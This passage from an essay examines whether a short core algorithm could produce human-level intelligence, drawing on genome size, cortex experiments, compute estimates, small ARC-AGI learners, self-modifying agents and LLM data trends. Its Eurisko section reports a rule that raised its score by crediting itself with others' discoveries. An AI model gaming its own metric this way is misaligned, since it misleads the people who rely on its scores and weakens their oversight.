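The genome is therefore good evidence that a human-level learner can be described in no more than several hundred megabytes, plus some chemistry, but it gives no lower limit. The essential part could be a few pages long or take up most of the genome's useful content. Even 16 MB is far too long to find by blind search, since the year-long universal search on a supercomputer in the previous section reached programs of only 54 bits.

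### Zador's genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used similar numbers to argue that brains learn less than AI researchers tend to think. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he pointed out that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits. Specifying the target of each of 100 trillion connections would therefore take $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome can store only rules for wiring, such as which types of cell connect to each other. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck.

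Many animals can nevertheless do difficult things almost from birth. A foal walks within hours, which leaves little time for learning. Zador concluded that the rules that fit in the genome must already encode much of an animal's ability, and that evolution produced most of the ability that AI researchers attribute to learning.

He and his colleagues Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi and Alexei Koulakov later tested the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small artificial neural network to represent the genome. It took labels for two neurons in a larger network and computed how strongly to connect them. The small network could encode some standard networks in several orders of magnitude less space than a full list of their connections. Before any training, the networks built this way sometimes performed almost as well as fully trained ones. They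 also adapted better to new tasks on complex problems, but not on simple ones.

These results show that a short set of rules can produce useful wiring. But the researchers found the rules by training, just as evolution found the genome by selection. A short description can take a very long computation to find, which is why Hutter suspected that intelligence might be complicated after all. The genome's 750 MB also leaves room for plenty of built-in knowledge, so the bottleneck doesn't show that the genome contains only a general learner.

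### The rewired ferrets

If general rules wire the brain, a region might be able to learn from whatever signals reach it. Mriganka Sur's group tested this by redirecting signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. They reported their best-known results in *Nature* in April 2000.

Signals from the eyes and ears normally pass through separate relays in the thalamus, deep in the brain, on their way to the cortex, its folded outer layer. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes surgery on newborn ferrets in which researchers damaged a midbrain structure that receives fibres from the eyes, and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory relay. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory relay, which sent their signals on to the auditory cortex. The timing matters because a newborn ferret's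 relays have not yet finished connecting to the cortex.

In a normal visual cortex, small groups of neurons respond to lines at particular angles, and these groups form an orderly map. Nielsen reports that a similar but messier map appeared in the rewired auditory cortex. Some neurons also responded selectively to the direction of movement, according to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*. In the auditory relay, incoming fibres formed clusters for each eye, as they do in the visual relay. However, the new signals didn't change the arrangement of the relay's own cells.

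In a related experiment, the researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. *Against cortical reorganisation* reports that the ferrets could still recognise lights as lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, but not after they also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. So the auditory cortex was using the visual signals it received to help the ferrets see.

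How well they saw is less clear. Detecting a light doesn't require a map of angles, and *Against cortical reorganisation* argues that a generic ability to detect signals is enough to explain the behaviour. On this account, the auditory cortex applied its usual computation to a new input rather than taking on a new function. Sur's group itself suggested that the auditory and visual cortex may process signals in similar ways. The auditory cortex may also not be purely auditory even in ordinary ferrets, since *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports neurons there that respond to light.

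Similar processing in two regions supports the core-algorithm claim, whether or not either region changed its function. But both regions handle sensory signals, so the experiment doesn't show that the same procedure produces language or mathematics. Ferrets have a cortex but neither language nor mathematics. If a single cortical algorithm underlies human intelligence, its power must depend heavily on the size of the cortex, its inputs, or something else that ferrets lack.

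### A uniform cortex or specialised regions

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in the 1970s that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. The cortex has a similar layered structure almost everywhere, and he argued that a patch becomes visual or auditory mainly because of what it connects to.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, defends a broader version in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argues that the brain learns all its significant mental procedures, and that the genome supplies only the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a few simple circuits. He contrasts this with the theory of evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as a collection of programs that evolved to solve separate problems, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate.

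Cannell argues from the limits of the genome. Genes can specify every connection in a brain of 1,000 neurons or fewer, he says, but in a larger brain they have to specify whole regions by repeating a pattern. The main visual area of the human brain contains about 200 million neurons, and he sees no reason to think that its initial design is more complicated than that of any other region. He also cites blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that they process the echoes largely with parts of the cortex normally used for vision. Humans are unlikely to have evolved a special module for this.

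The main evidence against a compact core algorithm is how similar human brains are to one another. Anatomists find the same specialised regions in nearly the same places in everyone. Minsky, who denied that intelligence has a single principle, pointed to hundreds of brain regions with different internal arrangements. Nielsen adds that all known cultures share some complex behaviours, including music, dance, a taboo on incest between mother and son, and languages with verbs and pronouns.

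A uniform cortex could produce the same map in everyone if the nerves from the eyes and ears always arrived at the same places. Nielsen suggests more generally that different regions might arise from common principles, and gives gravity as an example. Shared behaviour is also weak evidence for special machinery in the cortex, because people everywhere have similar bodies and face many of the same problems. But none of this explains abilities that appear before an animal has had time to learn.

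In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone proposes that evolution guides learning through many specific cost functions, which are measures of error or failure that a learner tries to reduce. Different cost functions could train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs. Marblestone also describes the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out knowing almost nothing, and a steering subsystem, which guides it.

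This division matters for step 1 because the cortex could run one short algorithm while the steering subsystem contains a long list of rewards and reflexes that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If a learner can't become intelligent without that list, the list counts towards the length of the core algorithm. A programmer might be able to replace it with something simpler, such as a reward for making accurate predictions, but no one has shown this would be enough.

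### Byrnes's cortex argument

In 2025 Byrnes argued that the cortex is proof of a powerful learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't found. He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units that start with random settings and all run more or less the same algorithm. People who doubt that the cortex is uniform can apply his argument to the whole brain, whose design has to fit in the genome. That design changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, but it later allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

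Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes reasons that someone could turn a correct and complete theory into a program with human abilities, but existing simulations are only toys. He therefore expects a new kind of AI, very different from large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. He thinks that once this new kind does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take as little as zero to thirty person-years of further research.

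He also expects it to need very little hardware. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimated what it would take to run a program as good at science as John von Neumann, once researchers had spent a few years making it efficient. He measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

1. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each one passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. That makes at most $10^{14}$ signals a second.
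2. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report Byrnes used, allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for each signal. Byrnes chose 1, because one plausible account of what synapses do amounts to a few simple logical operations.
3. The brain then needs at most $10^{14}$ FLOP a second. An RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card for gaming computers, performs $8.3 \times 10^{13}$.

Byrnes considered this a generous upper limit, because a program that uses the brain's method of learning wouldn't have to imitate the brain's cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He thought avoiding this imitation might reduce the requirement by a further factor of 100, though he didn't justify that number. He estimated a 75% chance that one gaming computer from 2023 would be enough.

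That figure is for running the finished program. For training, Byrnes observed that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about as much brain activity as 20 years of the engineer's work. By 2025 he was guessing that one consumer graphics card could also train a human-level AI from scratch, perhaps over many months. He expected the total to be a thousand times less than developers used to train language models in 2022, when the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. These assumptions give very different training times on one RTX 4090 running at full speed:

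| Assumption | Total FLOP | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years at $10^{14}$ FLOP a second | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 24 years |
| One-thousandth of GPT-4's training | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | 8 years |
| 20 years at $10^{12}$ FLOP a second | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 3 months |

Training on one such card within months therefore requires something close to the unexplained factor of 100. Byrnes thought researchers would use about ten data-centre chips, each far more powerful than a gaming card, and finish in a couple of weeks. A small company or university group could still afford this equipment, so his warning doesn't depend on training with a single card.

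Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes (GB) of useful information, which is what someone would accumulate by storing 100 bits a second for 25 years. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, which is enough for the original amount but not for the new upper limit. Byrnes kept his 75% figure because he had already left a wide margin.

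Cannell also believes in a general learning algorithm, but he thinks Byrnes underestimates the hardware it would need. Commenting on Byrnes's hardware essay, he pointed out that graphics cards reach their top speeds only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers. Each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others, so a table of the brain's connections would consist mostly of zeros. Cannell calculated that a card working this way would need about $10^{17}$ FLOP a second, a thousand times Byrnes's limit. Fetching the connections from memory would alone occupy about 100 cards. He added that a program could store the same knowledge in less space, but using it would then take more calculation.

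Byrnes doubted that the brain gains much from its bulky storage. He estimated that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, uses about a tenth as much computing as the brain's language areas for comparable thinking. Cannell found the two roughly equal and stressed that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the data. He thought the brain's many connections let it learn so much from so little. Neither has a working brain-like program to measure, and their estimates differ enough that the hardware needed could be a gaming computer or a small data centre.

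### Culture, training and existing neural networks

Some of Byrnes's readers objected that a human brain achieves little on its own. It takes about 5 to 15 years of upbringing to become useful, and no one knows of a brilliant person who grew up without human contact. On this view, a correct simulation of the cortex might seem useless until it had a body, a childhood and a society. The failure of existing simulations would then be weaker evidence that the theories behind them are wrong.

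Byrnes accepted that a simulation would need suitable training but thought this would be easy to provide, since many children teach themselves mathematics or programming once they have books or the internet. He also pointed to the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical sign language that no adult had taught them. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, he argues that billions of humans can invent language and technology from scratch, whereas language models can't invent language without first learning from existing language.

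The children in Nicaragua show that brains can create part of a culture without copying it. But the children had one another, and their families already lived in a complex society. Simple artificial networks have done something similar on a far smaller scale. In 2017 the AI researchers Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel reported that agents in a simulated world had developed a basic language to coordinate their actions, without learning from human text.

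Human dependence on culture counts most strongly against the idea that a program could start from nothing and quickly surpass everyone. Anatomically modern humans took well over 100,000 years to invent writing. A new AI could skip that history by reading what people have written, but much of its ability would then come from data rather than from the core algorithm.

Another reply is that AI researchers have already found the main principles of the cortex. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Several network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models, and none does much better. That could mean they have all reached the same limit and most further gains come from size. Cannell cites studies in which activity in language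 models resembles activity in the brain's language areas, and infers that the two do mostly the same computations.

Byrnes answered with an imaginary case in which the visual cortex uses one type of neural network and scientists know only a cruder type. After training on the same images, the two would develop similar features, and the scientists might decide that they were the same. They could easily overlook that the brain learned from far fewer examples. This is a fair warning about the studies of language areas, because similar results don't prove a similar method of learning. But the brain could also need fewer examples because its network is larger or because evolution built in some guidance, so this difference doesn't prove that it has an undiscovered algorithm.

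Byrnes still makes this argument. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised in February 2026, he expected a new kind of AI that could be trained from random settings to human-level ability with very little computing. He added that such small training runs would let researchers test improvements much faster than they can with language models. His introductory series on brain-like AI, last revised in June 2026, still describes it as not yet invented.

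### What evolution's success implies

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or any understanding of brains. Engineers can plan, test one part at a time and copy what they find in nature, so it seems they should be able to produce intelligence too. This argument is about step 3, whether someone can find a suitable program, and it doesn't require the program to be short.

However, evolution's search was enormous. In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to repeat it. She assumed that all the animals alive at a typical moment together performed about $10^{25}$ FLOP a second, mostly in tiny creatures such as worms. Over a billion years, or about $3 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, this comes to roughly $10^{41}$ FLOP, which is about $5 \times 10^{15}$ times the computation used to train GPT-4.

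Researchers might need far less computation than Cotra's total. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and each new generation often took years, while an engineer can select directly for intelligence and discard failures at once. But the total counts only the activity of nervous systems, not the environment that tested them. A programmer would have to simulate some substitute for its food, predators and weather.

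In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a deeper problem. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they always find that it evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Suppose that $10^{20}$ planets have life. If intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, $10^{19}$ planets have observers. If it evolves on one in $10^{18}$, only a hundred do. In both cases, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so they can't tell from that alone which case they are in.

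In the second case, Cotra's figure would be far too low, because it covers only one lucky planet. Repeating the process would take about $10^{18}$ attempts on average, or $10^{59}$ FLOP in total. The selection effect doesn't weaken the genome calculation in the same way. The human genome holds 750 MB however lucky evolution was to find it, so luck affects how hard a program is to find, not whether a program of that length can exist.

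Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Some hold that we should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers who would exist if they were true. In the example, this rule favours easy evolution by $10^{17}$ to 1 and restores the original argument. Shulman and Bostrom considered both this rule and the rival one, which gives no such preference, and didn't base their argument on either.

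They also looked for evidence less distorted by the selection effect. Octopuses solve problems, but their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. Humans could have existed without any of these animals being clever, so the animals' abilities suggest that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to flexible problem-solving. All of them inherited neurons from shared ancestors, though, and the origin of neurons might have taken extraordinary luck. Even if it did, engineers can copy neurons. The later step from a clever animal to one that does science has happened only once on Earth, as far as anyone knows, and the selection effect fully applies to it.

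## Experiments with small learners and self-modifying programs

Researchers have built and tested small learners and programs that edit their own code, though nobody has built the brain-like learner that Byrnes expects. Several of the recent small learners were tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every object moves one cell to the right. The solver gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if every cell is correct. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

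### CompressARC

CompressARC is the closest of these systems to Solomonoff induction. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, reasoned that the shortest program that reproduces the known grids will probably fill in the missing one correctly. Trying every program would take far too long, as it does in universal search, so they searched only among programs that follow a fixed template. For each puzzle, the procedure does the following:

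1. It draws random numbers and feeds them into a small neural network with 76,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does.
2. The network produces a full set of coloured grids, including the missing one.
3. The procedure estimates how many bits it would take to specify the input and to correct every error in the known grids. The missing grid doesn't count.
4. It adjusts the input and the network to reduce that total, and repeats the process 2,000 times.

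CompressARC's answer is roughly the grid that appears most often in the missing place. The program starts from random settings for each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070 gaming card. It solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles. A standard image-processing network that also learned from one puzzle at a time solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles.

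The gains levelled off. CompressARC solved 15% of the evaluation puzzles after 500 steps, 19.25% after 1,000, 21.5% after 1,500 and 20% after 2,000.

Liao and Gu also designed the network's layers by hand for this kind of puzzle, using the training puzzles as a guide. They think particular layers account for particular abilities, such as cropping a picture or joining dots with lines. CompressARC can't count, rotate a shape or repeat an operation many times. Another researcher's program, which used no neural network and only tried combinations of hand-written rules, scored 40% on a private set of ARC puzzles. So a designer's knowledge of the puzzles can help more than a general preference for short descriptions.

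CompressARC doesn't fully minimise description length either, because its total leaves out the network's parameters. Liao and Gu call this "somewhat reckless". At 32 bits each, the parameters would take up 2.4 million bits, while four pairs of the largest grids take up only about 24,000 bits uncompressed.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 for a network with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples. The network has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, an arrangement based on the brain. It refines an answer by repeatedly passing its internal state through both modules. The paper compared it with much larger language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which scored 34.5%. OpenAI's stronger o3 had already reached 87.5% in 2024.

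The 1,000 examples included the solved pairs from the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers HRM had to find. The researchers also turned each puzzle into as many as 1,000 variants by rotating it, flipping it, moving it or swapping its colours. During the test, HRM attempted 1,000 variants of each puzzle and submitted the two most common answers as its guesses. More rounds of refinement during the test helped with Sudoku but made little difference on ARC.

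The organisation that runs the ARC tests then investigated which parts of HRM mattered. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, its researchers report a score of 32% on 100 hidden puzzles, which they considered impressive for such a small model. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%. They then changed one part of the system at a time:

- They replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. The score fell by only about 5 percentage points, even though they had not tuned the transformer.
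- They varied the number of times the network refined its answer in training. One refinement raised the score by 13 points over none, and eight passes doubled the score of a single pass.
- They trained it only on the solved pairs from the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the other 560 puzzles. It still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full set.

The last result means that HRM learned mostly from the puzzles on which the researchers tested it and gained little from practice on others. It also can't attempt a puzzle unless it saw that puzzle's identification label in training. ARC Prize concluded that HRM works much like CompressARC, and guessed that it would score about the same if it had to learn from one puzzle at a time. HRM's repeated refinement also contributed more to its performance than its resemblance to the brain did. HRM therefore provides little support for the idea that copying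 the brain's organisation reveals a powerful core algorithm.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) kept HRM's refinement but replaced its two modules with a single network. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has two layers and 7 million parameters. It stores a current answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. In each cycle, TRM updates the notes six times, then uses them to update the answer. It runs three cycles per round, for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5% for HRM on the same public puzzles.

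A university group could afford the training run, which took about three days on four H100 data-centre chips. At full speed, the chips would perform about $10^{21}$ FLOP in that time, or one twenty-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

Making TRM bigger lowered its score on very hard Sudokus, from 87.4% solved with two layers to 79.5% with four. Raising the number of repeated steps also lowered the score, to 84.2% in one test and 85.8% in another. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspected that larger networks memorised the small training set, but had no theory of why repetition works so well. Larger networks might therefore do better with more data, and more repetition might help on harder problems, which Jolicoeur-Martineau did not test.

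TRM also shows that a small learner can be far from general. The version that solved 87.4% of the Sudokus solved none of the mazes. A version with a different kind of layer solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. Each result also required separate training, so no single trained network could solve both kinds of puzzle.

The best large language models already scored well above all these results, and they have improved since. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model on ARC-AGI-1. The scores below come from different sets of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

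| System | Parameters | Training material | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | One puzzle at a time | 20% |
| HRM | 27 million | 960 puzzles and their variants | 40% (32% on hidden puzzles) |
| TRM | 7 million | 960 puzzles and their variants | 45% |
| Search with hand-written rules | None | None | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not published | Vast amounts of text and other data | 97.5% |

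The small networks still learned far more from a few hundred puzzles than most AI researchers would have expected. The domain was narrow, and a designer can list many of the useful operations in advance.

### Counting what a small system gets from outside

"Small" can refer to any of several things a system receives: its code, its designers' knowledge of the task, its training data, its computing power and any other trained model it uses. The code, the designers' knowledge and the other model all add to the initial system's description length. The training data doesn't, but it shows how much the system depends on its surroundings to grow.

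By this count, the number of parameters in TRM is almost irrelevant to whether it is compact. Its 7 million parameters start at random and training sets their final values, so they measure the size of the trained result. The learner itself is a few pages of code, as is a large language model before training.

The 7 million figure also understates the size of the trained result. TRM stores a separate list of 512 numbers as a label for every variant of every puzzle. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 variants of each, the labels contain about 490 million numbers, or 70 times the advertised figure. They would be useless for any other puzzle, but the network relies on them to select which rule to apply.

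The designers' knowledge is harder to count. When they train a network on copies of a puzzle with the colours swapped, they teach it that the rule rarely depends on particular colours. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a later network with just 2 million parameters. Its designers built it to treat symbols as interchangeable, so it doesn't have to learn this from examples. This makes the trained network smaller by moving some of the knowledge into the code.

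The variants also help during the test. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), an independent analysis of a trained TRM, attributes a substantial part of the model's score to voting among the answers to different variants. This is fair, because people also bring knowledge to the puzzles. But a system that depends on knowing which changes leave an ARC puzzle essentially the same would need new guidance for chemistry or law.

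### Automated searches for learning rules

All the systems above use learning rules that people invented. A program that could find better rules for itself would be more relevant to the core-algorithm claim, and researchers have had some success building such programs.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search that started with a population of empty programs, repeatedly changed them at random, tested them on learning tasks and kept the best performers. It eventually rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. On suitable tasks, it also found techniques similar to two that people had invented: randomly disrupting a network during training so that it doesn't memorise examples, and making smaller adjustments as training goes on.

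The first of these experiments made the search easier, because other neural networks had produced the correct answers for its tasks and a neural network was therefore an unusually good solution. The researchers then switched to sorting small photographs and allowed a wider range of operations, to reduce the bias towards known methods. The experiment shows that blind changes and selection can find a real learning algorithm. But the algorithms were ones that people already had or could easily understand, and the search program itself never improved.

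Five years later, a team at Google DeepMind used an automated search to find a reinforcement learning rule that beat the human designs. The rule determines what an agent should predict about the future and how it should change its behaviour in response. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a forerunner from 2020, had reported that such a rule, learned in toy environments, also worked on Atari video games.

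The newer search ran many agents that learned by the current rule, measured their performance, and adjusted the rule so that later agents would do better. Searching with 57 Atari games produced a rule called Disco57. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, gives its Atari score as 13.86, which is higher than the score of any earlier rule designed by hand. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Disco57 also worked on several games that were not used in the search, including NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game.

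The gains had not levelled off. A second rule, Disco103, came from a wider variety of environments and did even better. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* paper, conclude that automated methods may lead the design of such rules in future, because they improve with more data and computing. The researchers also found that the rule had agents predict things people hadn't specified, such as upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be.

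This is the strongest evidence in this section that a machine can find a general learning rule that people missed. But the rule is a trained neural network, not a short formula, and developing it required a large collection of games. The rule trains agents to play games but does not help find the next rule. An agent that uses it still has to learn each new game by playing.

These searches provide stronger evidence when they succeed than when they fail, because one success proves that a working program exists, while even a thousand failures leave open the possibility that an untried program would work. How much a failure should count depends on how likely the search was to find a working program if one existed. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a practical core algorithm exists. If past experiments had only a 5% chance of finding it, their failure should lower your estimate to about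 49%. If they had a 90% chance, it should fall to about 9%. Researchers have tried a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of short programs, but they have concentrated on the ones that looked promising, so it is hard to say where between these two cases the past experiments fall.

### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

Lenat built one of the best-known self-modifying programs before he and Feigenbaum argued for the importance of knowledge. Eurisko, which he developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, contained rules of thumb that could change one another and themselves. It proposed a change to a rule, tested it, and scored the new rule by how useful it had been. Lenat applied Eurisko to a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships, and its unusual fleets won the American national championship in 1981 and 1982.

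Lenat did much of the work himself. He went through Eurisko's results between runs, threw out the bad ideas and encouraged the good ones, and he later claimed about 60% of the credit for the first win. Eurisko also showed that a self-modifying program can raise its measured performance by exploiting the measure. One of its rules did nothing useful but earned a high score by finding successful discoveries and adding its own name to the list of rules credited with them.

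Eurisko also benefited, less visibly, from its programming language. Lenat and John Seely Brown later examined AM, an earlier Lenat program that explored mathematics by making small changes to definitions. They concluded that AM had worked partly because it was written in Lisp, where a small change to a mathematical definition often produces another meaningful one. In most other subjects, a random change to a program produces nonsense.

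In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed a stricter design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. This would rule out harmful changes as long as the machine's assumptions were correct. But useful proofs about complicated software are extremely hard to find, and the design remained largely theoretical.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

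In 2025 the AI researcher Jenny Zhang and her colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system, which they describe in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), works on coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and repair software. Because an agent is itself software, it can work on its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) runs this loop:

1. It chooses an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
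2. The agent proposes a change to its own code and makes it, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works as a coding agent, it goes into the archive with its score. If it doesn't, the DGM discards it.

The archive keeps mediocre agents because one may contain an idea that becomes useful several changes later. A search that kept only the best version would lose that idea. In the published experiments, the loop raised the agents' score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test in several programming languages. The improvements included better tools for editing files and better ways of checking and comparing solutions.

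Zhang and her colleagues treat self-modification as a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. Such an agent is closer to what Yampolskiy means by recursive self-improvement than a compiler that speeds up its own code. But the rise in score from 20% to 50% doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier. The score measures how well an agent repairs other people's software, while the growth factor $r$ from the start of the report depends on the size of each improvement relative to the last. The DGM also can't change the part of the loop that manages the archive and chooses parents.

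Several later systems address these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. This comes closer to measuring $r$, because an agent with a modest score may still produce strong descendants. Live-SWE-Agent, also covered in the survey, changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), hyperagents can edit the procedure that produces the modifications and have improved in more than one domain.

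All these systems rely on a large language model to propose the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* notes that no one could build a workable version of Schmidhuber's idea until powerful language models became available. The DGM edits the instructions, tools and ordinary code around its model, but never the model's parameters. ARC Prize reports that a search method called SOAR does retrain its language model, using records of the model's own attempts to write puzzle-solving programs, and that this brought open-source models to as much as 52% on ARC-AGI-1. SOAR still starts with a model that has already learned from vast amounts of human text and code.

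The seed is therefore far from compact. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models, but DeepSeek R1, an openly available language model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which is nearly 900 times as much as the human genome and far more than the code that the DGM rewrites.

AutoML-Zero uses a loop similar to the DGM's, changing programs, testing them and keeping some, but its changes are random. It started from empty programs and had to search to arrive at small neural networks, while the DGM's model proposes sensible edits to working software from the start. The two systems had different tasks and computing budgets, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the loop alone is weak and that a self-modifying program needs a source of good proposals.

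Someone who believes in a compact core could reply that the language model also grew from a short program, because its training code is short and its parameters start at random. They would count the training code as the seed and the 671 gigabytes as part of what it grew into. That is fair, but it makes the model an example of a program that learned from an enormous amount of data, with a large company paying for the computing, rather than one that rewrote itself.

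## What large AI systems show about ideas, data and computing power

Large language models are the closest example so far of one version of the core-algorithm claim, in which a simple algorithm gains its abilities by learning. A short program learns from text, and the resulting model can write essays, repair software and answer questions about law or chemistry. But training a leading model takes buildings full of chips and more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, so people on both sides of the dispute cite these models as evidence.

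### Code, weights and data

In *microgpt*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, presents a 200-line Python file that trains a small language model and generates text with it. The file reads a set of documents, splits them into pieces called tokens, predicts each next token with a network similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. It uses no outside libraries. In a note at the top of the file, quoted in the commentary *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), Karpathy calls the file "the complete algorithm" and adds that "everything else is just efficiency".

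A model's weights are the values its parameters have after training. They are far larger than the code:

| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's file (200 lines of 40 characters) | 8 kilobytes |
| Training code of 5,000 lines | 200 kilobytes |
| The human genome | 750 MB |
| Weights of an open model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each | 2 terabytes (2 million MB) |
| Ten trillion words of training text | 60 terabytes |

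The weights take up 250 million times as much space as Karpathy's file. But compactness refers only to the size of the program, so a compact learner with broad abilities already exists. The file does rely on the Python language, a much bigger program, but most of Python has nothing to do with learning, just as most of an egg cell's chemistry has nothing to do with intelligence.

Efficiency still matters. Hutter's AIXI*tl* is also complete apart from efficiency, and no computer could run it long enough to be useful. Language models are practical, but only for organisations that can pay for the training. They therefore support step 1 of the catastrophe argument much better than they support the idea that someone could do all this cheaply. They also don't show that the same short program would reach superintelligence with more data and computing power.

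### The bitter lesson and the case for data

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for simple, general methods in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods that make good use of more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. Similar shifts followed in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving with more computing power.

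People who think the core has already been found can point out that the training code contains almost no facts about the world, and that developers have obtained much more capable models by running similar code on a larger scale. But Sutton's general methods succeed because computing keeps getting cheaper, so his essay gives little support to the fear that a program could rapidly become superintelligent on an old laptop. Lenat and Feigenbaum were also partly right that AI systems need knowledge, although training can supply it without anyone typing in the facts.

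Others think most of the progress has come from data. AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited examples. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) suggests that developers have mostly widened and improved the data instead. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge similarly criticizes forecasters for tending to credit algorithms with any improvement that extra computing doesn't explain.

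Patel and Han tested this with small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. They trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model. The earliest text collection contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the latest drew on much of the web and used a trained filter to select useful pages. They then gave the models ten fairly easy tests.

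Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a new recipe was useful even without new data.

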